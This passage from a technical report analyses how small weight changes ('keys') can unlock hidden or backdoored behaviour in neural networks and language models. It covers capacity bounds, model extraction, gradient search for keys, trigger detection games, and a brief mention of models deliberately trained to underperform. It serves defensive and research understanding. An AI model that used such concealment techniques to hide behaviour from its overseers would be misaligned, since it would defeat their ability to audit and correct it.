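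*Re-Key-Free, Risky-Free* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) applies a related method to language models. It locks a finished model by setting a small set of its most influential weights to zero, and the key consists of the missing values. The method was tested on three image models and on the language models BERT, RoBERTa and DeBERTa. With the key, the models performed at least as well as fully fine-tuned ones. Without it, accuracy fell almost to chance, for example to 1.02% on a task with 100 classes. Restoring a few weights can therefore make a useless language model useful. But a useless model is conspicuous, so the experiment doesn't test whether a locked model can pass as normal.

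*Division and Union* is closer in purpose to the ownership study. Its method trains a watermark into a network and then splits it in two. The owner publishes the main part and keeps a small sub-network private, and the watermark responds only when the two are together. This key supplies a missing part of the network, whereas Fu and Li's key changes existing weights.

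## What the network stores and what the key supplies

When a key changes a single weight, as in Fu and colleagues' digit classifier, the network already stores most of the hidden behaviour. At the other extreme, a key equal to the difference between two unrelated networks supplies a whole behaviour. The number of bits in a key limits how much it can contribute, so anything beyond that limit must come from the network.

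### Counting the networks a key can reach

If θ is fixed and the key changes k parameters, each stored in b bits, the key can produce at most 2^(kb) different networks, because each parameter has at most 2^b possible values. A key that changes 100 weights in a 16-bit format therefore carries at most 1,600 bits. Specifying the key more precisely doesn't raise this limit, because the network stores θ + δ in 16 bits.

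These 100 weights have 2^1600 possible settings, so they can store at most 1,600 bits. An arbitrary choice among ten labels takes log₂ 10, or about 3.32 bits, per image, which comes to about 1,601 bits for 482 images. So for any network, there is some way of labelling those images that no change to these 100 weights can produce.

The choice of which weights to change can also carry information. Specifying which 100 of VGG-16's 138 million parameters to change takes about 2,180 bits, compared with about 1,600 bits for their new values. The total is about 3,780 bits, still less than 500 bytes.

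Let m be the length in bits of the shortest program that computes the hidden behaviour. Given θ, a program needs only the key and instructions for running a network, which take kb + c bits for some constant c. So θ must contain at least m − kb − c bits of information about the behaviour. *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) similarly defines memorisation of a text as the length of its shortest description minus the length of its shortest description given the model.

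In the toy network with two subnetworks and a switch, the key supplies one bit and θ contains all of B. When the key is at least as long as the behaviour, the bound falls to zero or below, and the key may supply the behaviour, though it doesn't have to. A random key for a layer of 128 by 128 weights, like those of Fu and Li, takes up 524,288 bits in a 32-bit format, but their keys contain no information about the trigger because they drew them without reference to it.

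With a long key, it is possible that neither the network nor the key contains the behaviour on its own. A one-time pad, for example, takes the behaviour as a string of bits and flips every bit where a random key of the same length has a 1. The result and the key are each random on their own, but together they give back the original. This fails when the key is shorter than the behaviour, because the 2^(kb) possible keys then give a shortlist of candidates that must include the right one. In that case θ contains some information about the behaviour, although nobody could extract it by searching through 2^1600 candidates.

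### One number with unlimited precision

The parameter-space theorem has no such limit, because its parameters are real numbers and a real number has infinitely many digits. Boué (2019), in *Real numbers, data science and chaos*, shows how much this assumption permits. His formula fits any dataset with one adjustable number α:

f(x) = sin²(2^(xτ) · arcsin √α)

Here x = 0, 1, 2, … numbers the data points, and τ sets the accuracy in bits. With the right α, the formula reproduces a drawing of an animal, a recording of a voice saying "Hello world" or a small colour image.

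A simpler version works on the binary digits directly. It scales the data to lie between 0 and 1, writes each point as τ binary digits, and joins the digits to make α. For the data 0.75, 0.25 and 0.5 with τ = 2, the digits are 11, 01 and 10, so α is 0.110110 in binary, or 0.84375. Multiplying by 4 moves the digits two places to the left, and dropping the whole part removes the first two. Starting from 0.84375, doing this twice gives 0.375 and then 0.5. Each of these three numbers is within 1/4 of the corresponding data point, and a large enough τ makes the error as small as desired.

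The formula doesn't compress the data. To encode 1,000 data points at 8 bits each, α needs about 8,000 bits, or 2,400 decimal digits. Boué also shows that the formula can't predict anything beyond the data already encoded in α.

If a key δ replaces α, the repaired theorem covers this formula. So there is a network in which a key of one real number can select any of 2^8000 datasets. But no ordinary number format can hold that key, and the network would have to amplify the key's last digits by a factor of about 2^8000. The sawtooth network in the discussion of depth works similarly. Each layer doubles the key and folds the result, which brings one more binary digit to the front.

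A similar trade-off applies to any key that is a single number. Suppose the key lies between 0 and 1, and the output never changes by more than L times the change in the key. Two behaviours that differ by more than 2ε at some input need keys more than 2ε/L apart, so the key can select at most L/(2ε) + 1 behaviours that all differ from one another by that much. With L = 1,000 and ε = 0.05, that makes about 10,000 behaviours, or 13 bits. Doubling L adds only one bit.

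### How much a network can store

Real networks are finite, so "any continuous function" can only mean any function that fits in their parameters. A network with P parameters of b bits each has at most 2^(Pb) possible settings, and training uses only a fraction of this capacity.

Morris and colleagues measured that fraction for small transformers, the kind of network behind current language models. They trained the models on random sequences, which have no pattern to learn, so a model can get better at predicting a sequence only by storing it. As the dataset grew, the amount stored rose, then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. Doubling the precision from 16 to 32 bits raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83. Most of the bits in a weight therefore carry no data that the model can use.

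Measured capacity varies between set-ups. In *Physics of Language Models* (2024), Allen-Zhu and Li trained models on invented facts and found a capacity of 2 bits of knowledge per parameter, even after they compressed the weights to 8 bits each. At that rate, a model with 7 billion parameters can store 14 billion bits, which they estimate is more than English Wikipedia and textbooks contain together. The figure depends on how often the model sees each fact in training. *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?* (2026) cites 2 bits per parameter after 1,000 exposures, but only 1 bit after 100. For random labels, *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports about 0.78 bits per parameter in small transformers. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) takes 2 to 4 bits as the usual range.

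If these figures are roughly right for image classifiers too, capacity is no obstacle to a simple backdoor. Fu and Li's digit network has about 118,000 parameters, so even at 1 bit each it can store about 118,000 bits. Their trigger is a patch of 36 pixels, which takes 288 bits at 8 bits per pixel, and the chosen label takes about 3 more. Storing a new arbitrary label for each of the 60,000 MNIST training images would take about 199,000 bits, which might not fit, particularly since the network also has to classify digits normally.

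The same method can measure how much a key stores by itself. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, freezes a network's weights and trains pairs of thin matrices whose products are added to some of the weight matrices. The trained pairs, together called an adapter, are a weight key in the sense used here. Tan, Du and Feng (2026), in *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, trained adapters on random sequences of 704 bits each. On a small language model, the adapters stored 2.0 to 3.4 bits per trained parameter, compared with 3.95 when all the weights could change. On Qwen2.5-0.5B, a model with half a billion parameters, an adapter with 550,000 parameters stored 2.53 bits per parameter, or about 1.4 million bits of data that the original model did not contain.

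Tan and colleagues also attached an adapter to a network with random weights. At first it stored only 0.71 bits per parameter, because the random network's output layer was too weak to give any token (a word or part of a word) a probability above about 2%, whatever the adapter did. After they added one trainable number that multiplied all the output scores, the adapter stored 3.23 bits per parameter. The same adapter with the same extra number stored 2.96 on a pretrained network. So a large key can supply the content itself, and the network only needs to pass the signal on with enough gain.

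How much an adapter stores also depends on where it is placed. In the small model, an adapter with about 37,000 parameters stored 3.06 bits per parameter when attached to the feedforward parts and 2.03 when attached to the attention parts, which combine information from different positions in the text.

### Amari's theorem about random networks

Several theorems show that a network can acquire almost any behaviour through a limited kind of change, even if nobody has prepared it to do so. Amari (2020), in *Any Target Function Exists in a Neighborhood*, shows that the parameters for any target function lie close to those of any sufficiently wide random network.

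The theorem covers networks with p units in each layer and starting weights drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance proportional to 1/p. The n training inputs are random, independent and bounded, and their target outputs are also bounded. As p grows and n stays fixed, the probability tends to 1 that the parameters that best fit the n targets lie within a certain distance of the starting parameters, and this distance shrinks to zero.

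Amari measures distance with the norm this report uses for keys. For a network with one hidden layer in which only the output weights change, the distance is of order 1/√p, while the starting output weights have norm of order 1.

A single training input shows why. The output is v · z, where v is the list of output weights and z the list of p activations. The smallest change to v that raises the output by 1 has norm 1/‖z‖, by the same formula that Evans and Tanner use. If the activations are about 1 in size, ‖z‖ is about √p, so a wider network needs a smaller change. With p = 10,000, the change has norm 0.01, and a typical weight of 0.01 moves by about 0.0001, or 1%. These 10,000 small changes are enough because their effects on the output all have the same sign.

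With n training inputs, the change has to satisfy n conditions, but there are p weights to adjust. As long as p is much larger than n, the order of magnitude stays the same. Amari notes that his argument no longer holds once n grows beyond the order of √p, which is roughly 100 training inputs for a width of 10,000.

"Any target function" in the theorem therefore means any list of n output values. The changed network may output anything between the training inputs. Amari suggests that a similarly small change might give a good approximation everywhere for sufficiently smooth functions, but he says this would need a separate proof.

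The information about the target is in the change Δv, which Amari computes from the errors at the n inputs. The random network contains none of it, because its weights were drawn at random before the target was chosen. Δv can hold this information even though its norm is small. With n = 100 and p = 10,000, the targets take 800 bits at 8 bits each, and the key has 10,000 numbers to store them in.

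The weights have to be stored with enough precision to record small changes. At a width of one million, each weight moves by only about 0.1% of its typical size. In bfloat16 that is less than half the gap between neighbouring numbers, so most weights would round back to their old values.

### Changing only the biases, the rank or the order

Williams and colleagues' theorem about random weights and trained biases has a similar structure. Their proof for feedforward networks uses the biases to switch units off, so N units give 2^N possible selections, or N bits. But switching a unit off can take a large change in its bias, so the target need not be near the starting network. They also prove a version for recurrent networks, which feed their activations back into themselves and can approximate systems that change over time.

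Zeng and Lee (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Low-Rank Adaptation*, prove that low-rank changes can turn one fully connected network into an exact copy of any smaller one. The rank has to be at least the width of the first network times the depth of the target, divided by the depth of the first network. In the version restated in *GraphLoRA* (2024), the frozen weight matrices are assumed to be invertible, and the biases change too. Below the required rank, the result only bounds the error, and *Rank-Accuracy Trade-off for LoRA* (2026) points out that this bound doesn't depend on the rank.

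The key is made of low-rank changes, but it contains at least twice as many numbers as the network it is supposed to reveal. Suppose the frozen network has 20 layers of 1,000 units and the target has 2 layers. The required rank is 1,000 × 2/20 = 100. A rank-100 change to one layer takes 2 × 1,000 × 100 = 200,000 numbers, so changing all 20 layers takes 4 million, while the target has at most 2 million weights. The ratio is the same at other sizes. For transformers, Zeng and Lee's result requires a rank of half the embedding size, which is the length of the list of numbers that represents each token. The two thin matrices then contain as many numbers as the square matrix they change.

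In *Neural Networks Trained by Weight Permutation are Universal Approximators*, Cai, Chen and Qiao (2025) reorder a network's weights without changing their values. They consider a ReLU network with one input between 0 and 1, equally spaced biases, and output weights in positive and negative pairs. With enough units, such a network can approximate any continuous function on that interval through some reordering of its output weights. A version of the result holds for random biases and weights, with probability as close to 1 as desired, if two additional numbers that scale and shift the output can be adjusted.

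The order of 1,000 different weights can encode log₂(1000!) bits, or about 8,529. But if the weights average zero, a random reordering typically moves the weight vector by about 1.4 times its norm, which is not a small change.

| Theorem | Starting network | What changes | What the result can match | Size of the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amari | random, very wide | weights and biases | any values at n inputs | norm shrinks as the width grows |
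| Williams and colleagues | random, very wide | biases | any continuous function on a compact set | no limit |
| Zeng and Lee | any with invertible weight matrices | low-rank part of the weights, and biases | any smaller network, exactly | limited in rank, not in norm |
| Cai and colleagues | equally spaced or random | order of the output weights | any continuous function of one input | usually large |

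In all four theorems, somebody chooses the change after seeing the target, whereas the designer of a locked network can choose the key first. The theorems therefore show how much a key can add to a network, but they aren't evidence that the network already contained hidden behaviour.

### Random changes to pretrained models

A pretrained language model is a different starting point because training has already put a great deal into it. In *Neural Thickets*, Gan and Isola (2026) added a small random number to every weight of such models and measured how often the change improved the score on a task. This frequency, which they call the solution density, rose with model size in Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. Most improvements were specialised, and a change that helped with one task often made others worse. Gan and Isola conclude that the weights of a large pretrained model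 lie in a thicket of task experts.

The changes are small for each weight but not in total. Their standard deviation was 0.005 per weight, which gives a norm of about 436 for a model with 7.6 billion parameters.

To use these experts, they tried up to 5,000 random changes, kept the 50 that did best on a small set of examples, and had the 50 resulting models vote on each answer. This worked about as well as standard methods of further training, but achieved almost nothing on models without pretraining. The random changes don't depend on the task, so the examples only determine which 50 of the 5,000 are kept, a choice that takes about 400 bits to specify. Almost all the knowledge behind the answers must come from the pretrained model.

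Some of what the search found was superficial. On GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, the method raised a 3-billion-parameter model's score to 86.7%. Of that score, 19.0 percentage points came from problems that the original model had solved but answered in the wrong format, and 12.3 from problems it had got wrong.

Gan and Isola also asked whether somebody might have trained the models to underperform on purpose, in which case random weight changes might simply be undoing the effect of that training. They think this is unlikely, mainly because the gains also appear in the base model of OLMo-3-7B, whose training data and methods are public.

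In a reply, *Rethinking Neural Thickets without Weight Perturbations*, Dufour, Gardès and colleagues (2026) cast doubt on the thicket itself. They left the weights unchanged and added a random number to the output score of each token in the vocabulary, using the same numbers for every question. Selection and voting worked as before. On MATH-500, a set of harder problems, this raised OLMo-3-7B-Instruct from 63.3% to 81.3%, compared with 74.7% for random changes to all the weights with the same number of candidates. With 5,000 candidates and the original protocol, the two methods did not differ significantly in 22 of 28 combinations of model and task, and each was better in three of the other six.

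A fixed list of preferences for some tokens over others can't contain any mathematics, so the model must already have been able to solve the extra problems some of the time. A majority vote over ordinary random samples of its answers gave 77.7%, without any search for experts. Dufour and colleagues also found that a linear approximation of the weight changes' effect on the output scores reproduced about 90% of the resulting changes in the preferred token.

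They don't claim that nothing of interest lies near the pretrained weights, and their language experiments stop at 7 billion parameters. On weaker models, selecting good candidates helped more than voting alone. But the gains in *Neural Thickets* are no longer good evidence that the surrounding weights contain experts, and they are even weaker evidence for hidden ones.

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *On Potentiality and Actuality of Foundation Models*, repeated the random search on 18 language models. They tried 300 changes at each of several sizes and kept the best 20. On GSM8K, at least one of the 20 still helped with new problems in 12 of the models, and on average 20% of the kept changes did. They then searched for nine specific behaviours, such as answering in a given language. This search succeeded in only eight models, and three of the behaviours were not found in any model.

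Their main experiment separates what a change supplies from what the model supplies. They trained one constant list of numbers per layer and added it to the activations for every input. Since the addition is always the same, any difference between the answers to two questions must come from the frozen model. Averaged over 17 tasks and the 18 models, accuracy rose from 62.0% to 74.6%, compared with 74.5% for a typical LoRA adapter. On one of the models, the constant lists contained about 40,000 numbers and the adapter contained 9.2 million.

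For two further behaviours, a letter cipher and a lookup table, the right answers were arbitrary, so the models could learn them only from the new training data. A cipher that replaces each of 26 letters takes only about 88 bits. The constant lists had room for such rules and again worked as well as LoRA. But Gröger and colleagues found that the table the lists store produces nothing on its own, and that the model provides the ability to use it.

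As training goes on, the network can also come to store a behaviour that the key once had to supply. Gröger and colleagues tested early versions of OLMo-2-7B on writing in 42 non-Latin scripts. After 9 billion tokens of pretraining, a LoRA adapter could produce at least 40 of the scripts, but constant lists produced only 7 or 8. After 105 billion tokens, the constant lists produced 38 to 41. The adapter had to supply most of the ability at first, but later the constant lists were enough.

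### A key of 26 bytes

Training can also find useful keys far smaller than an ordinary LoRA adapter. In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) fixed a set of directions in advance, partly at random and partly from the model's own weight matrices, and trained only 13 numbers that set how far to move along them. In a 16-bit format this key takes 26 bytes, although it changes many weights. Training it with reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers, raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct from 76% to 91% on GSM8K. Training the same number of parameters to imitate written solutions raised the score only to 83%. A key of a single number still added about 4 percentage points.

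Twenty-six bytes are too few to hold a method for solving word problems. Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues offer one possible explanation: the model already has the knowledge, and training only has to change its style, for example towards longer answers. The size of the gain also depends on the test. In their comparison on harder problems, the same model scores 88.2% on GSM8K without further training, a figure they take from another study, and 91.8% with 13 trained parameters. Much of the 15-point improvement may therefore come from prompts and formats. They tested only mathematics, where Qwen models may have seen similar problems in pretraining. Llama models barely improved with fewer than five parameters.

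Reinforcement learning works with such small keys partly because it strengthens answers that the model already gives sometimes. Tan and colleagues showed the limits of this by putting secret numbers in an adapter's training records. Training on the written answers stored 92% of the information in two-digit secrets and 60% of that in eight-digit ones. Reinforcement learning stored none, because the model almost never guessed a secret and so never received the reward.

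### When a small key is evidence of preparation

A small weight change that produces a behaviour is weak evidence that somebody hid the behaviour in the network. In Amari's random networks, the change contains the whole behaviour. If a model can already solve a problem in one sample out of three, the solution isn't hidden. The evidence is stronger when the behaviour is arbitrary and takes many more bits to specify than the key contains.

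Suppose somebody picks a behaviour at random from 2^m equally likely ones, and the people who trained the network knew nothing about the choice. Keys of k parameters with b bits each can reach at most 2^(kb) of these behaviours, so the probability that any key works is at most 2^(kb − m). For example, a random 100-digit number takes about 332 bits. If a key of 13 parameters of 16 bits each makes a model print that number, the probability of a coincidence is at most 2^(208 − 332), or 2^(−124). The number must have been in the training data or the weights, whether or not anybody meant to hide it.

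A better score in mathematics gives no such evidence, because many different networks would achieve it. If one random change in a thousand improves the score, about ten bits are enough to specify one that does, even if no one has prepared the network.

The calculation is valid only if the behaviour was fixed before anyone looked for the key, because any change to a network produces some behaviour that could be described afterwards. It also requires both the behaviour and the key, so it cannot confirm that a network was prepared until the key is known.

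## Whether someone without the key can find it

The locked network's outputs don't determine what a key would do, even if the searcher knows the output for every possible input. With white-box access, how hard the key is to find depends on how the network responds to weight changes that are near the key but not equal to it.

### What the labels reveal

Fu and Li present a theorem about surrogate-model attacks, in which a rival sends many inputs to a network, trains a copy on the answers and examines the copy for the owner's mark. According to the theorem, there can be two networks that disagree on at most a fraction ε of ordinary images when locked, but agree on no more than a certain fraction of triggered images when unlocked with the same key.

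The main text gives that second fraction as 1/ε + ε. This is at least 2 for any positive ε, and a fraction of images can't exceed 1, so the property as printed rules out nothing. The appendix has 1/c + ε but doesn't define c. Here c is probably the number of classes, since two unrelated labellings with ten classes agree on about a tenth of the images. The corollary for a fixed key gives a stronger bound, because the agreement on a finite set of triggered images can be zero if the network is wide enough.

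Therefore, nobody can work out the unlocked behaviour from the labels of ordinary images alone, however much computing power they have. The theorem also means that an owner's test for proving theft may fail on a copy trained on the locked network's answers, because the copy need not respond to the key.

### Recovering parameters from exact outputs

Research on model extraction seems to suggest the opposite. In *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models*, Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov (2020) recovered the parameters of ReLU networks from their outputs. They copied a network with 100,480 parameters, trained on handwritten digits, using about 3 million queries and less than an hour of computing. The copy's output differed from the original's by at most about 2^(−25), or 0.00000003.

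Carlini and colleagues look for inputs at which a unit turns on or off, because the slope of the output changes there. For example, the output of the seven-parameter network in the first section has slope 0 below x = 0, slope 1 between 0 and 1, and slope 0 again above 1. Someone who queries the network and finds the two bends learns that one unit turns on at 0 and adds 1 to the slope, and that another turns on at 1 and subtracts 1. In a deeper network, Carlini and colleagues recover the first layer this way, remove its effect and repeat the procedure on the next layer.

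Sarangi, Sverdlov and colleagues (2026), in *Finite Probes Suffice*, calculated how many queries are enough to identify a network's function. Their main theorem covers analytic activation functions, a class of smooth functions that includes tanh. For networks of a given shape with q parameters, almost any choice of 2q + 1 inputs is enough: if two such networks give the same outputs at those inputs, they give the same outputs everywhere. For Fu and Li's digit classifier, which has 118,000 parameters, this is about 236,000 inputs. Someone who can also read the activations of every hidden layer needs far fewer. For almost all parameters, and activation functions that never give two inputs the same value, it is enough to use one more input than the width of the widest layer, counting the input as a layer. For a digit classifier whose widest layer is its 784-pixel input, 785 inputs are enough.

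No finite set of inputs identifies the function a ReLU network computes. A network with three hidden units can produce a narrow "hat" that rises from zero and returns to zero between two neighbouring test inputs, so the tests miss it. Random sampling still identifies the function approximately. With L layers and q parameters, a number of samples proportional to L·q·ln q is enough that, with high probability, any network that matches the outputs on those samples has a small average error.

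### Why exact outputs are still not enough

Extraction does not contradict Fu and Li's theorem, because it uses much more than labels on ordinary images. Carlini and colleagues assume that the querier knows the architecture, can send any input and receives the raw output, computed with 64-bit precision. Two networks that give ordinary images the same labels can differ on any other input, and in the scores that determine the labels.

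Two networks with the same output at every input can respond differently to the same key. In the seven-parameter network, the second hidden unit has an incoming weight of 1, a bias of −1 and an outgoing weight of −1. Doubling the incoming weight and the bias and halving the outgoing weight gives a copy with the same output everywhere. If the key adds −1 to the outgoing weight, the original's output at x = 3 changes from 1 to −1, but the copy's changes from 1 to −3. Queries can reveal the product of the incoming and outgoing weights, but not the individual weights or the order of the units within a layer.

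Dormant units are a larger gap. In the network that puts A and B side by side, the second term of the locked network is max(0, B − 1), which is zero because B never exceeds 1. Replacing B with any other function that never exceeds 1 leaves the locked output the same at every input, so nobody can extract B by querying the locked network.

Theorems that recover a network's parameters allow for exceptions. For example, if a unit's output never changes, its outgoing weights act like biases, and the two can't be told apart even from the hidden activations. These exceptions have zero volume in parameter space, so a randomly chosen network almost certainly isn't one, but weight-key constructions rely on constant units. With smooth activations, a dormant unit may still affect the output slightly, since a sigmoid unit with an input of −20 outputs about 0.000000002. Someone querying the network might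 detect that in a 64-bit output but not in a label.

At best, then, a black-box searcher ends up with a network equivalent to the locked one. They still have to look for the key.

### Guessing a direction

Suppose now that the searcher can read θ and knows which k parameters the key changes, but the network unlocks only when the weight change points in nearly the same direction as the key. The cosine of the angle between two directions measures how close they are. It is 1 when they are the same and 0 when they are at right angles. In k dimensions, the probability that a random direction has a cosine of at least c with the key is at most exp(−kc²/2).

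A short geometric argument proves this for c up to 0.7. The possible directions are the points of a sphere of radius 1, and those whose cosine with the key's direction is at least c form a cap. Joining the cap to the sphere's centre gives a cone whose share of the ball's volume equals the cap's share of the sphere's surface. Every point of the cone lies within √(1 − c²) of the point at distance c from the centre in the key's direction. The cone therefore fits inside a ball of radius √(1 − c²), which has (1 − c²)^(k/2) times the volume of the original. Since 1 − c² is at most exp(−c²), the bound follows.

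| Entries in the key, k | cosine at least 0.1 | at least 0.3 | at least 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.95 | 0.64 | 0.29 |
| 100 | 0.61 | 0.011 | 0.000004 |
| 1,000 | 0.0067 | 3 × 10^(−20) | 5 × 10^(−55) |

When k = 1,000, a searcher making a million guesses a second would need about a million years, on average, to find one direction with a cosine of 0.3.

This protects the key only if few directions unlock the network. Suppose the network unlocks whenever a weighted sum of the key's entries passes a threshold. Any guess that points even slightly towards the best direction then works if it is long enough. In 1,000 dimensions, a random direction typically has a cosine of about ±0.03 with the best direction, and a random step about 32 times as long as the shortest working key passes the threshold roughly one time in six. But a step that long changes 1,000 parameters at once and may damage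 the network's ordinary behaviour.

The guesses in Fu and Li's 100-key test failed even though their cosine similarity to the real key was about 0.75. The similarity was that high because every entry was positive.

Guessing is much easier when the key changes few parameters. In a network with 118,000 parameters, a searcher can try 20 new values for each weight, one at a time, in about 2.4 million trials. A key of five weights is much harder to guess this way, because there are about 2 × 10^23 ways to choose the five. But the searcher doesn't have to try them all if changing one of the five already has a visible effect.

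### When gradients help

A gradient shows how the output would respond to a small change in each parameter. For a simple example, suppose the output is A + s·(B − A), where s is a smooth switch:

s = 1/(1 + exp(t − w·δ))

Here w·δ is a weighted sum of the key's entries, and t is the threshold. In the locked network, δ = 0 and s is close to 0 if t is large. The gradient of s with respect to δ is then about e^(−t) times w. The searcher can therefore find w, up to a constant factor, with one gradient calculation, and w is the most effective direction for a key. Someone guessing keys would need an astronomical number of attempts to get that close.

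The gradient becomes less useful as t grows. With t = 5, the factor is about 0.007. With t = 20, it is about 0.000000002, which a 32-bit number can still represent, although the ordinary effects of other weights may hide it. With t = 200, the slope is so small that 32-bit arithmetic rounds it to zero. A ReLU switch's slope is exactly zero whenever its units are off, so it doesn't need such a high threshold.

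A designer can also make the switch respond only very near the key. Suppose the key has k entries, each between 0.1 and 0.9, and the network unlocks only if every entry is within 0.05 of the right value. A guess drawn evenly between 0 and 1 succeeds with probability 0.1^k, or 10^(−20) for 20 entries, and the slope is zero almost everywhere else, which stops a gradient search. However, the network has to compare the key with something, and in a simple ReLU version the right values appear in the biases, where a white-box searcher can read them.

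The searcher also needs a quantity to maximise. In Fu and Li's design, the right key barely changes the labels of ordinary images, so it has no obvious effect until an image contains the trigger. The searcher would therefore have to look for the key and the trigger together, and would also find many combinations that nobody planted, because changing enough weights can give almost any network a backdoor.

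Fu and Li's training objective evaluates the network at only two weight changes, zero and the key. It doesn't penalise a response to half the key or reward a flat slope around zero. Trained networks might therefore switch to the hidden behaviour gradually enough for gradients to help someone find the key. Fu and Li don't report how their networks behave between these two points, although the owner of such a network could easily measure it.

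### What a trigger rule learned from labels cannot hide

Gradients are useless for some families of functions, even though the functions vary everywhere. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) compared two secret rules that decide which inputs act as triggers. Each input was a list of 16 numbers between 0 and 1,023. Under the simple rule, an input was a trigger if the number in one secret position was at least 512. Under the harder rule, an input was a trigger if its weighted sum, calculated with 16 secret weights, left a remainder of at least 512 when divided by 1,024.

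Gradient training fails on the harder rule because most pairs of rules in the family are almost uncorrelated. A wrong guess at the weights usually matches the true rule on about half the inputs, even when it is close to the right weights, so the error doesn't indicate how to improve the guess.

Kaneko fine-tuned four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using up to 10,000 triggers for each rule. An attacker's model was trained to print a fixed phrase in response to triggers. A defender's model started from the same base model and was trained on the same number of labelled examples to say whether an input was a trigger. With the simple rule, the attackers' models reached an accuracy of 86% to 94% on new inputs and the defenders' models 85% to 93%. With the harder rule, every model scored between 48% and 51%, where 50% is chance. The attackers' models still got 82% to 87% of their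 training examples right, so they had memorised examples without learning the rule.

Kaneko proves that this symmetry is general for an attacker who installs the rule only through the labels of training examples. If the training procedure produces a model that follows the rule, the procedure is itself an algorithm for learning the rule from labels. A white-box defender with as many labelled examples can run the same procedure. An attacker therefore can't use labels alone to install a rule that is too hard for every efficient learner. (The experiment is weaker evidence about hardness in general. Sixteen numbers are too few for cryptographic security, so a method other than gradient training might recover the harder rule.)

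The defender's advantage depends on having those examples. In another test, the trigger was a set of one to ten strings that all had to appear in the text. Kaneko used an existing search method, PICCOLO, to propose likely triggers and labelled each one by the backdoored model's response. With one or two strings, these labels worked as well as perfect ones. With ten strings, most runs failed to reach 95% accuracy with 10,000 examples.

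Fu and Li's scheme falls outside the theorem because their training evaluates the network with the key added, so information about the key reaches the weights by a route other than labels. A defender also could not collect labelled triggers from the locked network, since it gives triggered images their ordinary labels.

### Why universal approximation does not make the search hard

The corollary for a fixed key guarantees that suitable parameters exist for every pair of behaviours, but it doesn't imply that the hidden behaviour is hard to find. The side-by-side network with a switch satisfies the corollary, and both of its behaviours are easy to read from its parameters. Some other network with the same two behaviours would also satisfy it, but may be impossible to interpret in practice.

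Strictly speaking, hardness is a property of a family of networks of growing size, and it describes how the searcher's computing time grows with network size. A single network can't be hard to search in this sense, because there is always a short program that has its key written in and prints it.

*On Hiding Neural Networks Inside Neural Networks* (Guo, Wu and Weinberger, 2020) proved that it is NP-complete to decide whether some secret rearrangement of a network's weights makes it perform well on a given set of labelled examples. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) showed that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, a malicious trainer can plant a backdoor that no efficient test detects. This holds for any model when the test has only black-box access, and for certain models built on random features even when it has white-box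 access.

A problem is NP-complete if proposed answers are quick to check and a fast method for solving it would also give a fast method for every other problem whose answers are quick to check. Most computer scientists believe that no fast method solves every instance of an NP-complete problem, but many instances may still be easy.

For example, it is NP-complete to decide whether some of the numbers in a list add up to a given total. But if the list is 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and the total is 19, the answer is easy to find by repeatedly taking the largest number that still fits, which gives 16, 2 and 1. The same method works for any list in which each number is larger than the sum of all the smaller ones.

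Guo and colleagues conclude that detecting a hidden network is computationally infeasible, but their theorem proves less than that. If the common belief is right, detection must be hard for some networks and datasets, but it could still be easy for every network that their training produces. The theorem also depends on restricting the change to a rearrangement of the weights. If the searcher can change the weights freely, a suitable change usually exists simply because ordinary training can teach the network the secret task.

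A proof that a cipher is secure has to show typical-case hardness, meaning that a key drawn at random is hard to find, except with negligible probability. Goldwasser and colleagues obtain such a guarantee by assuming that certain cryptographic problems are hard on average. But their backdoors respond to input triggers, and their white-box result covers only a restricted type of model. No comparable proof is known for weight keys in networks trained in the ordinary way.

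### Recognising a trigger when it arrives

A defender who only has to recognise a trigger, and not find one in advance, has an easier task. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, define it as a game with four steps:

1. The attacker chooses a distribution of inputs and an ordinary function f from a given class. Each function in the class labels inputs 0 or 1.
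2. Chance picks the trigger from that distribution.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function f* from the same class. It has to differ from f on the trigger, but on no more than a fraction ε of all inputs.
4. The defender receives either f with a random input or f* with the trigger, and has to say which. They can read the whole function.

The trigger in the second step must be random. An attacker who could choose it could make each of the two functions look like an altered version of the other, and the defender could not tell which was the original.

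Whether the defender can win depends on how flexible the class of functions is. The VC dimension, d, measures this flexibility as the largest number of inputs that functions in the class can label in every possible way. A defender with unlimited computing power almost always wins if ε is much smaller than 1/d.

The winning method works because the backdoor affects few inputs. The defender draws about 1/(5ε) random inputs and labels them with the suspect function. This sample has at least a four-in-five chance of containing no altered inputs. The defender uses the sample to predict the label of the input in question, repeats this with many new samples and takes a majority vote. If the vote differs from the suspect function's label, the defender reports a trigger. The proof sketch implies an error rate of at most about 15dε, which is 1.5% when d = 1,000 and the backdoor affects one input in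 a million. For a large neural network, d may be so big that the guarantee covers only extremely rare triggers.

The exact method takes far too long to run in practice. Christiano and colleagues show that an efficient version exists whenever an efficient algorithm can learn the class from random examples. For small decision trees with evenly distributed inputs, defence is even easier than learning. A decision tree reaches its answer through a chain of yes-or-no questions, and a rare backdoor has to lie at the end of an unusually long chain, so the defender only has to check the chain's length.

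For Boolean circuits of polynomial size, no efficient defence exists under standard cryptographic assumptions. An attacker can obfuscate such a circuit so that reading it doesn't help an efficient defender. Christiano and colleagues think ordinary training is unlikely to produce their construction, but they find it more plausible that a trained network could be obfuscated in a looser sense. They add that a defender with access to the whole training process may have enough information to find the trigger anyway.

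Nobody in the game has to find a weight key, but one version of the game could apply to weight keys. A key acts as an input to the layers after it, so a defender who receives a proposed weight update could ask whether that update is a trigger. Fu and Li's random keys resemble the random trigger in the game. To use the theory, the defender would have to treat the network as a function of both the input and the weight change, and nobody seems to have calculated the VC dimension of the class of such functions.

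### Searching with weight changes

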